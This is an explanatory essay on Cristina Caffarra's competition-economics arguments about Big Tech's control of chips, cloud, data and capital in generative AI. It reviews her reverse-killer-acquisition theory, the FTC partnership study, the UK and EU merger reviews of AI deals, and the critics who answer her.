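# Cristina Caffarra on Big Tech's hold over generative AI and foundation-model markets

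## Caffarra, the layers of the AI industry, and her 2020 theory of technology takeovers

Cristina Caffarra is a competition economist who argues that the companies dominating digital markets are extending their power into generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, code and other content. In her account, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a few others do this by controlling the chips, cloud computing, data and capital that AI developers cannot do without, and by making deals that tie promising start-ups to them. Her later writing adds control of the channels through which products reach users. The argument builds on a paper on mergers that she wrote with two colleagues in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

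Caffarra has worked both for and against these companies. Her clients included Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, as well as governments and companies opposed to Google and Meta, according to Project Liberty's *Cristina Caffarra*. Global Data Innovation's *Dr. Cristina Caffarra* describes a 25-year career in economic consulting. From 2006 to 2022 she headed the European competition team of Charles River Associates (CRA), which supplies economic analysis in antitrust cases.

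She now chairs the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, which campaigns for European-owned digital infrastructure. According to the EuroStack Initiative's *A foundation to BUILD*, its first board included executives of Proton, Nextcloud and Ecosia, which compete with American firms in email, office software and web search. The foundation wants public bodies to move part of their purchasing to European suppliers, so its members stand to gain if she wins the argument. It denies being a lobby, and the EuroStack Initiative's *Who We Are* adds that none of its supporters is paid for advocacy. This interest is a reason to check her evidence carefully, but it cannot explain the 2020 paper, which came years before EuroStack, when her own employer was advising on deals of the kind she criticised in it.

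### The AI stack and some antitrust terms

People in the industry speak of an AI stack, a set of layers that each supply the next. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Nvidia sells most of them, and Google designs its own. The next layer is the cloud, the data centres whose computing power developers rent, chiefly from the three "hyperscalers", Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The third is data, the text, images and code from which a system learns. Developers combine all this to train foundation models, large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. The companies training the most capable ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. The top layer is applications, the chatbots and coding tools that people use.

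One company can occupy several layers at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* points out that Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building models, suits Google's own chips, which customers rent through Google's cloud. A lab that starts on the model layer has to rent the layers underneath. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* traces OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon to this need for computing power.

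Economists say a company has market power when it can set prices or terms without being constrained by rivals. A cloud company has it if it can raise the rent on its chips by 20% and its customers pay because they have no alternative. Foreclosure means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need, or offering them worse terms. For example, the same cloud company might keep its newest chips for its own model and make a competing lab wait six months for them. A theory of harm is an antitrust authority's required explanation of how a deal or practice damages competition. If a cloud company wanted to buy a chip designer, the authority would need an argument beyond their size, such as that the merged company could withhold chips from other clouds and would profit from doing so, and that customers would end up paying more.

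Such an explanation is hardest to give when the buyer and target do not yet compete, and Caffarra was interested in takeovers of this kind in 2020.

### Killer and reverse killer acquisitions

In a killer acquisition, a company buys a young firm to end a product that might have become a rival. The phrase comes from research on pharmaceuticals by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, who conservatively estimated that about 6% of deals ended with the buyer discontinuing a competing drug project. In technology, the deals most often suspected of being killer acquisitions are Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but Facebook kept both services running, so "taming" may be the better word.

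In *How Tech Rolls*, Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti (2020) argued that acquisitions more often end the buyer's own project than the target's. Suppose a large platform wants to enter a neighbouring market such as payments. It has the engineers and money to build a product, and its internal documents show it weighing whether to build or buy. When a start-up with a working product comes up for sale, the platform buys it and either shelves its own effort or uses parts of the start-up to speed that effort up. Either way, customers get one product where there might have been two. Caffarra and her colleagues called this a reverse killer acquisition. Authorities had tended to allow such deals because the two products complemented each other and no existing product was withdrawn.

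They saw something of the pattern in three British cases: PayPal's purchase of the card-payment firm iZettle, the bid by Sabre, an airline-technology company, for Farelogix, and Amazon's purchase of a minority stake in the delivery company Deliveroo, similar to the stakes cloud companies later took in AI labs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried in each case that the buyer would give up its own plans. After in-depth investigations, it cleared PayPal and Amazon and blocked only Sabre, while an American court rejected the US government's suit against the Sabre deal. Caffarra and colleagues disclose in a footnote that CRA had advised on these cases, without the involvement of Crawford or Valletti.

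The paper uses Kenneth Arrow's 1962 analysis of what firms gain by inventing to answer the objection that nobody knows whether both products would have appeared, and that paying two teams to invent much the same thing is wasteful. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because part of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist already earns. Similarly, a platform that has bought a start-up's product has less reason to finish its own, which would mostly take sales from the one it bought. Two independent firms would both keep developing their products for fear of being overtaken.

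Caffarra and her colleagues treat this as a robust result with a few exceptions, such as when a merged firm can organise its research better than two firms could under a licence. Luca (2025), an economist at the consultancy Analysis Group, concludes from the research that there is no general rule, and that the effect of a merger on innovation depends on the market, the relation between the firms and the type of innovation. The disagreement matters because a legal presumption against a class of deals needs something close to a general rule to support it.

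The paper also responds to the argument that the prospect of a lucrative takeover encourages people to found and fund start-ups. It argues that venture capitalists already hesitate to fund direct challengers to a dominant platform's core business, so this encouragement is weakest where a challenger would matter most.

Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had bought nearly 500 companies since 2010, by a tally that Caffarra and her colleagues took from Wikipedia, and authorities had examined very few of the deals. These figures do not show how many of the deals did damage.

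Caffarra and her colleagues proposed reversing the burden of proof. Normally an authority must show that a merger will harm competition, and otherwise the merger goes ahead. Under a rebuttable presumption, a dominant platform would have to show how consumers gain, or the deal would be blocked. They argued for this partly because the platform knows what it was planning to build, while the authority has to guess. Pike (2020), in *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions and Merger Control*, a background paper for the OECD, also saw merit in presuming harm when dominant firms buy young ones, either in general or where the chance of harm is perhaps 25–30%. Such a rule would block some harmless deals. Caffarra and her colleagues accepted this after what they regarded as twenty years of authorities wrongly allowing harmful ones.

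### The trade-off in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a platform has a 60% chance of building a certain product, and a start-up independently has a 50% chance. Without a takeover, there is a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that both succeed, a 50% chance that exactly one does, and a 20% chance that neither does. If the platform buys the start-up, the combined team has a 90% chance of delivering a single product.

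Let one product be worth 1 to consumers, and two rival products together be worth V. Consumers can then expect:

- without the takeover, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × V
- with the takeover, 0.9 × 1

The takeover harms them when 0.5 + 0.3V is greater than 0.9, that is, when V exceeds about 1.33. Competition has to make the pair worth a third more than one product alone. This is not a demanding condition. In a simple textbook model, with a straight-line demand curve, no production costs and two sellers who each choose how much to make, going from one seller to two raises consumers' benefit by about 78%. (The sum leaves out the cost of the second project, which anyone worried about duplication would want to put back in.)

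A great deal hangs on the assumed 90%, however.

| Chance that the takeover yields a product | The takeover harms consumers if V exceeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 1.17 |
| 90% | 1.33 |
| 95% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.67 |

The threshold falls to exactly 1 at 80% because the chance that at least one product appears without a takeover is also 80%. A takeover that doesn't raise that chance hurts consumers if they benefit at all from competition.

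The platform's own prospects matter just as much. If its chance of building the product falls from 60% to 20% and the 90% stays the same, V must exceed 4 before the takeover does harm. Buyers therefore have an incentive to claim that they would not have succeeded alone, and Caffarra and her colleagues expected this. They put more trust in internal documents and in the buyer's own "build versus buy" valuations, but admitted that an authority would still have to use judgement.

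If the burden of proof required an authority to show that two products were more likely than not, it would have to clear this deal, because the chance of two is only 30%. It would have to do so even if V were 3, when the takeover would reduce consumers' expected benefit by more than a third. The 30% chance would, however, meet Pike's threshold of 25–30%.

### Critics and later evidence

Bishop and Lewis (2021), in *How Merger Control Rolls*, called the paper's arguments "weak and unsubstantiated" and defended the established practice of examining each merger in detail. Both wrote for RBB Economics, a consultancy that represents clients before competition authorities. They have a point about substantiation, because the 2020 paper says reverse killer acquisitions are more frequent but gives no count, only a handful of cases and a general remark about what internal documents tend to show. But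 case-by-case review is a poor answer to the complaint that most of the mergers were never reviewed.

The presumption could also work much like a ban if authorities stayed sceptical of claimed benefits. A platform could rebut it only by proving benefits, and such proof seldom succeeds. In its *Response to CMA merger efficiencies review* (2026), RBB Economics complains that benefits have rarely decided a British merger case.

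American enforcers took up part of the idea anyway. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Policy and Legal Standards for Build-or-Buy Decisions* explains that, under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, they may challenge an acquisition when the buyer could feasibly have entered the market itself. *Build, Buy, or Both?*, an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes the claim that American antitrust law favors internal growth over acquisition, and finds that Congress mainly wanted to close a loophole.

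In *Killer Acquisitions*, Ivaldi, Petit and Ünekbaş (2023) examined what happened after technology mergers. They started with 387 mergers in information and communication industries on the European Commission's register and narrowed them to 12. Eight were purchases by the big five, including WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Fitbit, and four were purchases by competitors in the same markets. Outsiders can rarely see what becomes of a product inside the company that bought it, so the researchers read competitors' annual reports. In seven of the 12 cases, competitors kept naming the target or the buyer as a rival, and in none did a competitor that had named the target stop doing so. Competitors' sales grew in six of the nine cases with usable figures.

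They also looked for new products, new firms, and competitors that listed on the stock market or took part in a merger, and found at least one such event in six of nine cases. In four of those six, the only event was a competitor's listing or merger, and Caffarra would hardly count another merger as a sign of health. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, concludes that there is little evidence for tougher law but acknowledges that the sample is small. The sample also includes only deals that the Commission was able to review, while the 2020 paper's complaint was about the hundreds of deals that nobody reviewed.

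More important for Caffarra's theory, the study tests whether the target survived but has almost nothing on the buyer's own project. The exception is a footnote about Fitbit, where Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that Google may have wanted a ready-made team and product instead of developing everything in-house. They offer this as the innocent explanation, but it is what the 2020 paper warned about.

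Ederer, one of the economists behind the 6% estimate, later studied technology acquisitions with Seibel and Simcoe, using a much larger sample. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (2025) covers 1,190 start-up purchases by the big five plus Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. They compared patenting in the fields where these firms bought start-ups with patenting in similar fields where they did not. A first acquisition in a field made no statistically significant difference, but patenting rose by roughly 20 to 30% after each of the second, third and fourth. The start-ups' existing patents also gained about 1.1 citations a year after the purchase, compared with a sample average of 0.8 a year per patent, and most of the increase came from companies other than the buyer.

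None of this looks like systematic killing, though Ederer and colleagues do not rule out individual cases. Most of the start-ups held no patents, so this part of the data does not cover their products. More than half of the acquired staff left within three years, and citations rose less where more of them stayed, which suggests that ideas spread partly because departing staff took them elsewhere.

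In about nine in ten of the study's cases, the buyer already held patents in the field it was buying into. These firms were usually working in the field before the deal, as Caffarra's theory of build versus buy requires. But holding a patent in a field doesn't mean a firm was close to having a competing product, and neither study counts the projects that buyers dropped.

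## 2024: how compute, data and capital carry incumbents' power into generative AI

By early 2024 the largest technology companies were mostly forming partnerships with AI developers rather than buying them outright. In these deals, a large company gives a developer money or computing power in return for a stake, a share of revenue or access to its technology. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, argued that such deals would help the companies already dominating digital markets survive a change of technology that might otherwise have unseated them.

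Her reasoning, in an essay published on 7 February 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a foundation model takes computing power, chips, data and money on a scale that few companies can manage.
2. Many companies will compete to turn models into products, but their rivalry does nothing to weaken whoever controls the layers underneath.
3. A major new technology is a rare chance for newcomers to displace the leading companies.
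4. The leading companies have hedged against this by building their own models and also backing the most successful start-ups.
5. Their stakes show them early where research is heading and may let them influence it, so they can keep their position whichever model wins.

She has in mind Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. She mentions Nvidia as the dominant chip supplier and an investor in start-ups. She says little yet about distribution to users.

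Caffarra calls the second step fundamental. A thousand companies selling travel assistants may compete away their profits, but each still needs a model, and the price of that model depends on how many companies supply models. She compares the supplier to a utility that owns the network and also sells to households. Such a company can overcharge rival retailers or shut them out to favour its own retail arm.

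Caffarra did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and thought a monopolisation case would be "ambitious" in such a young field. But she complained that the companies had offered no better defence than "AI needs assets and cash, we've got both, live with it".

### How concentrated the inputs were

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain why size helps. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, upfront, and answering each question afterwards costs little. They cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spread over a million customers, that is $130 each, and over 100 million it is $1.30. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the cost across industries as well.

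Yet they also found fierce competition among developers. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

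This complicates Caffarra's first step, because she counted foundation models as part of the concentrated infrastructure. In 2024 that description fitted the lower layers, chips and cloud computing, much better. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing at nearly three-quarters. Nvidia, which dominated the most concentrated layer, is not one of Caffarra's four companies, though it sells chips to them.

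She also wrote that the four companies' investment in AI in 2023 had far outstripped all other venture investment in the field. Gambacorta and Shreeti's figures support this for generative AI, which was her subject, but not for AI as a whole: big technology companies supplied 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups that year, but only 33% of the capital raised by AI companies of all kinds. The money mattered a great deal to the labs. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought the labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, leaving little or nothing for training the next one.

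Data is the weakest part of the argument. Korinek and Vipra expected developers to run short of good public text, which would favour companies with private stores of email, documents and video. But developers had begun training on text generated by other models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had models among the top four without owning a search engine or a social network. Gambacorta and Shreeti, who generally share Caffarra's worries, acknowledge that extra data may bring diminishing returns.

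SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*, from July 2025, provides more direct evidence of dependence. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinationals, traced the suppliers and sales channels of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. Eleven used Nvidia chips, ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models, and nine sold access to their models through those companies' platforms.

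A few companies had tried other ways to get computing power. xAI built a huge data centre in Memphis, the German company Aleph Alpha ran a modest one of its own and rented more capacity from Oracle and others, and Hugging Face trained one of its models on a French public supercomputer. SOMO concludes that such alternatives are open only to smaller projects and to start-ups owned by the world's richest man. Korinek and Vipra also consider xAI, but conclude that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Both conclusions make large-scale entry depend on having enough money.

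SOMO's count of who used which supplier gives little information about the terms. A start-up that can make three cloud providers compete for its business is much better placed than one contractually tied to a single provider, but SOMO counts both as dependent.

### Paying for a stake with computing power

The terms are in confidential contracts, and Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that this secrecy has held back analysis of the deals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the power to demand the contracts. It announced an inquiry into three partnerships on 25 January 2024. (Caffarra's essay gives the date as 26 February, almost three weeks after the essay itself came out.)

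The results appeared a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff used public reports and the contracts and internal documents that the five companies had supplied up to September 2024. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The published version blacks out many names and details, so a good number of findings concern "at least one" unnamed company.

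The labs had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' own clouds. Press reports and company statements gave these amounts:

| Partnership | Investment | Lab's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion of investment |
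| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this circular spending, and suggest that cloud companies may have used it to reduce what they stood to lose.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company invests 10 in a start-up, which spends 8 of that on the investor's cloud. Serving the start-up costs the cloud company 4. The stake therefore costs it a net 10 − 8 + 4 = 6, while an ordinary investment fund would pay the full 10. If the start-up's cloud spending stayed at 8, the cloud company could bid up to 14 before its stake cost more than the fund's.

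The advantage disappears if the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to other customers at full price. By serving the start-up, it then gives up the 8 those customers would have paid, so the stake costs 10 − 8 + 8 = 10. If the company could have sold only half the capacity, the stake costs 8.

The argument also depends on the investment winning the cloud contract, since a start-up might have rented from the same company anyway. One company said publicly that it had negotiated the investment and the contract separately, with different teams. But the internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw a link, and one listed the chance to secure a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

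Computing capacity was scarce in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft and Amazon told investors that they could not meet demand for AI computing, and in 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. The shortage probably meant that cloud companies got little discount on their stakes, but it also made foreclosure more plausible, because a processor that went to a partner was one that another developer could not rent. One company that had taken a stake also noted that it could sell the capacity to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

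### Six possible effects of a partnership

Caffarra lists six ways a partnership might affect competition even if the investor has no formal control over the lab. Civil-society organisations had raised the same issues in a letter to British and European regulators that January. The FTC report, published after her essay, gives examples of most of the six.

A company that supplies something a lab cannot do without may gain a say in the lab's strategy. In 2019, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and agreed to move its services to Azure. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. A lab that takes that long to switch providers cannot easily threaten to leave. At least one of the partnerships also gave the investor advance notice of important decisions.

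A cloud company that invests in an AI lab may get the lab's new technology before others do. SOMO found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic gave Amazon's cloud customers early access to Anthropic's models. The FTC found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud. It also found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

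Cloud companies may discriminate by giving a partner's rivals worse terms. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce processors. Some partner labs had discounts well above the advertised ones, but FTC staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately. The documents show a shortage and some favourable prices, but not a decision to withhold processors from a partner's competitors.

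An investor can keep an AI lab from becoming a rival, and may also slow its own AI development, as in the reverse killer acquisitions described in Caffarra's 2020 paper. The FTC found the kind of evidence for this that studies of technology takeovers had lacked. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI after investing in a lab. But other internal documents describe a partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model became competitive, and all three cloud companies kept developing models.

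*Steering of innovation.* The lab's research may drift towards what suits its investor. Anthropic helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips. The software for programming them works only with Amazon's chips, so the more Anthropic builds on them, the harder it becomes to switch. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Chip buyers might welcome that if it produces an alternative to Nvidia. Josef Drexl and Daria Kim are more worried. They see a particular risk that partnerships will weaken competition to innovate, according to the Max Planck Institute's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025), which introduces their paper.

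A company has an ecosystem advantage when it can use its complementary products and assets together to enter new markets. Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into its office software and search engine, and a lab with an equally good model but no office software cannot do the same. SOMO reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to run its historical archives, but could choose only among models on Amazon's cloud because the EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon.

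### The case for the partnerships

*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) offers the kind of defence Caffarra said she had not heard. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, sees the deals as an efficient division of labour. Labs are good at research, and cloud companies have the capital and data centres. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a viable business, and venture capital funds might well have refused to risk so much. Barnett therefore thinks critics ought to explain how else a lab like OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly.

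This argument is strong for the early years. Barnett's own table lists Microsoft as the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion funding round of 2023, but one of 15 in the $6.6 billion round of 2024, so other investors came forward once ChatGPT had succeeded. The need for money is a weaker explanation for the exclusivity and the access to confidential information, although an investor taking such a risk might reasonably have asked for something extra.

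Barnett also questions the idea of leveraging power from one layer into the next, using an argument associated with Chicago-school economists. Suppose customers will pay 100 for an AI service, one company controls all the computing power, and everything else costs 30. The company can already charge 70 for its computing power. Taking over the model business would earn it nothing more, because customers still won't pay more than 100.

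Barnett accepts an exception when a company's move into the next layer keeps out a competitor that is at least as efficient. His example is Microsoft's decision in the 1990s to give away a browser with Windows, when Netscape's browser threatened Windows' position. Caffarra's argument is closer to this exception than to the rule. She worries less about Google collecting a second profit on models than about labs that could displace Google coming to depend on it or a company like it. Barnett himself cites commentators who see ChatGPT as a threat to Google's search business.

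Much then depends on how tightly the deals bind the labs, and Barnett has good evidence on this. OpenAI agreed to supply its chatbot to Apple in June 2024. Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing became a right of first refusal in January 2025, and Microsoft gave that up too in October 2025. OpenAI has rented computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has undercut Microsoft's prices when selling to businesses.

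For OpenAI, this largely answers the worry about leverage over strategy. It partly answers the worry about discrimination, since Microsoft's competitors can license OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show whether other labs could get computing power on fair terms during the shortage. The investigations that Barnett considers premature may also have caused some of the loosening. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, when regulators were already examining the partnership.

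On the removal of potential rivals, Barnett can point to OpenAI's success. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American chatbot market, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot and nearly 6% for Google's Gemini. That hardly looks like a lab that its investor has tamed. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) takes a similar view of the industry as a whole. ICLE's *AI Partnerships and Competition* cites robust entry, falling prices and growing rivalry, and credits partnerships with giving start-ups capital, infrastructure and a route to customers. (ICLE lists *A ‘Minority Report’* among its own scholarship, so this is not quite a second opinion.)

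Korinek and Vipra's figures for 2024 support the claims about entry and prices. Barnett adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on the labs that charge for theirs. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from the open models of Meta and Alibaba. But Meta is one of Caffarra's four incumbents, and it could afford to give its model away because it makes its money from advertising. Market shares also don't show whether Microsoft would have built a better model of its own if it had never invested in OpenAI.

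On ecosystem advantage, Barnett replies that users benefit when Microsoft adds AI to its office software, and that American antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. He says other companies, such as Apple, Amazon and Google, can offer their own bundles. Caffarra would probably agree that they can, since rivalry among a few giants with ecosystems is compatible with her view that newcomers struggle without one. Barnett's better example is OpenAI, which by mid-2025 had begun to bundle ChatGPT with other services and take customers from Microsoft.

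He says much less about early access and the steering of innovation. He notes that companies often take minority stakes in start-ups partly for "market intelligence", and treats this as ordinary business, but it is less ordinary when the investor sells a competing product. Cloud companies in the FTC's study received their partners' financial results and customer numbers, and one recorded that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

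## 2024 to 2025: why merger review let the deals pass, and why she turned to infrastructure

In her February 2024 essay, Caffarra also proposed that companies disclose all their partnerships with AI developers and keep authorities informed afterwards. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", already required these gatekeepers to report planned mergers, but not deals that stopped short of a merger, as most AI partnerships did.

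Where a deal was a "merger in all but name", she wanted authorities to attach conditions. The investor might have to deal with other companies as well as its partner, or give everyone the same terms. She also suggested a rule against margin squeezes, in which a supplier charges rivals so much for an input that they cannot profitably match its retail price. For example, if a company sells access to its model for 80 per customer and its own chatbot for 90, a rival with other costs of 20 loses 10 per customer if it matches that price.

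Caffarra's broadest proposal was to treat foundation models, or some of their inputs, as common carriers, which, like railways, have to serve all customers without discrimination. She expected this to be hard to achieve, and thought any such rules would come too late to disperse the companies' power. They might at least stop the owner of a model from favouring its own applications. The duty would have made more sense for cloud computing and chips, which were much more concentrated than models.

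She already doubted that the DMA would help. She called it a "fragile tool" because regulators were struggling to change the existing gatekeepers' behaviour and had not yet designated any cloud service. She also saw little prospect of an ordinary antitrust case, so regulators would have to rely heavily on merger control.

### How the British cases closed

British merger law looked promising because it reaches well below a full takeover. But before the CMA can ask whether a deal harms competition, it has to establish jurisdiction. In 2024 this took three things:

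1. Two businesses had ceased to be distinct. It is enough for an investor to gain "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. The next level up is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, and a move from one level to the next also counts.
2. The target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal added to that share.
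3. No more than four months had passed since the deal took place or became public, whichever came later.

Mistral, a French lab, had agreed to rent computing power from Microsoft and to offer its models on Microsoft's cloud. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft also invested €15 million, which could convert into a stake of less than 1%. Microsoft supplied a fairly modest part of Mistral's computing, and Mistral could sell through Amazon and others. In May 2024 the CMA found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral and closed the case because it lacked jurisdiction. But it accepted that a computing contract could give such influence if the contract locked a lab in or restricted how the lab sold its technology. The law firm Weil saw the AI investigations as an opportunity to consider what influence contracts can give.

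Caffarra was scathing about this decision in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, a chapter she wrote for the AI Now Institute in October 2024, saying that the CMA "simply threw in the towel". That seems unfair on these facts, because a small investor with no board seat, no veto and no exclusivity is a poor example of the control she was worried about.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was a better target for her. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment, a right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues, and an agreement that made Amazon Anthropic's primary cloud provider. The CMA never decided whether this amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and no measure the CMA tried put the companies' combined share of supply at 25% or more. CCIA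 (2024), an association of technology companies, had predicted this outcome, noting that the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors in foundation models.

So in September 2024 this case also closed for lack of jurisdiction. Last year's sales are a poor guide to a company's importance when it has just raised $4 billion based on its prospects. Germany and Austria address this by also using a threshold based on the price of the deal.

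The CMA twice declined to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the CMA saw no reason to investigate then because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft briefed the CMA on a new agreement, under which it was investing another $10 billion. The CMA declined again because Microsoft had probably had its influence since 2019 and the new agreement did not change that. The deadline for reviewing the events of 2019 had long passed, so the only remaining route was to show that this influence had grown into de facto control. The CMA opened an investigation in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive.

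Much of the evidence in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) fits Caffarra's account. Microsoft's hold over computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published text is too heavily redacted to show why. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

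The CMA weighed this against OpenAI's deal with Apple, its new investors and the loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025. OpenAI also chose its own research, and when its board dismissed Altman, Microsoft learned of it less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then supported Altman's return, but so did most of OpenAI's staff, who threatened to resign. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction because Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

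Caffarra had anticipated this outcome five months earlier, in a footnote summarising Microsoft's defence that the authority had already found influence years ago, so a much larger investment changed nothing. Other critics suspected a political cause. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. She may be right, but the gap in the law would have existed under any government.

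### The one case decided on its merits

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi, including two of its three founders. It also licensed Inflection's technology and paid for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Caffarra puts the price at $650 million, but the sums are blacked out in the published decision.

In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA treated the hiring as a merger. It reasoned that a team and its know-how can amount to a business if they allow the work to continue elsewhere. It used visits to chatbot websites to reach the 25% threshold, and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Inflection added between 0 and 5 percentage points.

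The CMA could therefore ask whether the deal harmed competition, and in September 2024 it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Pi was about as capable as many rival chatbots, and Inflection had tried to set it apart by its emotional intelligence. But Inflection had struggled to gain and keep users, and competitors thought they could easily copy Pi's features. Inflection was also starting to sell models to businesses, but none of the potential customers identified anything that made its offer more attractive than those of established suppliers.

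Caffarra objected that a snapshot of market shares will never reveal market power in a new field. This does not describe the decision very well, because the CMA also examined Inflection's development plans and its importance as a source of new ideas. Her criticism that the CMA asked too narrow a question was stronger. Both of its theories of harm concerned the loss of Inflection as a competitor, and neither dealt with what Microsoft might do with the team after combining it with its cloud, software and rights in OpenAI's technology.

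The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it was too small for EU notification, so the Commission needed member states to refer it. Seven did. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Illumina/GRAIL, a biotech merger case, that a state cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven then withdrew their requests and the Commission made no decision, according to its statement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that it did not yet have the power to assess deals below its thresholds. In The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), Microsoft maintained that hiring talent "promotes competition" and is not a merger.

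Caffarra wrote that even when an agency finds something to investigate, the case fails at the next step, the theory of harm. But of these five proceedings, four in Britain and one in Brussels, only the British Inflection case reached that step. The others ended because of rules on control, turnover, deadlines and referrals, so a bolder theory of harm would not have saved them. Most of those rules are for legislators to change.

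### "Weaponization of scaled complements"

Caffarra nonetheless offered a new theory of harm, which she called "weaponization of scaled complements". Complements are assets worth more together than apart, such as chips, data and a team that can train models. She argued that a few companies own such assets on a scale nobody else can match, add machine-learning talent through deals, and use the combination to occupy a new field before others can enter. This, she said, shuts out alternatives, secures the companies' future profits and lets them decide the direction of innovation.

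Economists usually ask for a specific explanation of how power in one market harms competition in another. Caffarra wanted authorities to treat the aggressive pooling of assets as the harm itself.

An efficient investment can look exactly the same. A company that buys chips, hires researchers and launches a product a year before anyone else has occupied a field first, and its customers get the product a year sooner. To show harm, an authority would need evidence that capable rivals stayed out or fell behind because of something other than a better product. It might find that the company had withheld chips, demanded exclusivity or written in its own documents that it was buying a team to keep it from others, but these are the specific mechanisms that Caffarra wanted to get away from.

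One established way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an investment would make sense if it excluded nobody. Suppose a cloud company spends 10 to launch a coding assistant. If it expects to earn 12 with its rivals still in the market, it has an ordinary reason to invest. If it expects to earn 7 with them and 15 without them, the investment pays only if they leave. The test is too lenient in some cases, since a company that would earn 12 with rivals and 20 without them passes even if it drives them out. In AI, both forecasts would also have been largely guesswork, because nobody knew what a model would earn in three years.

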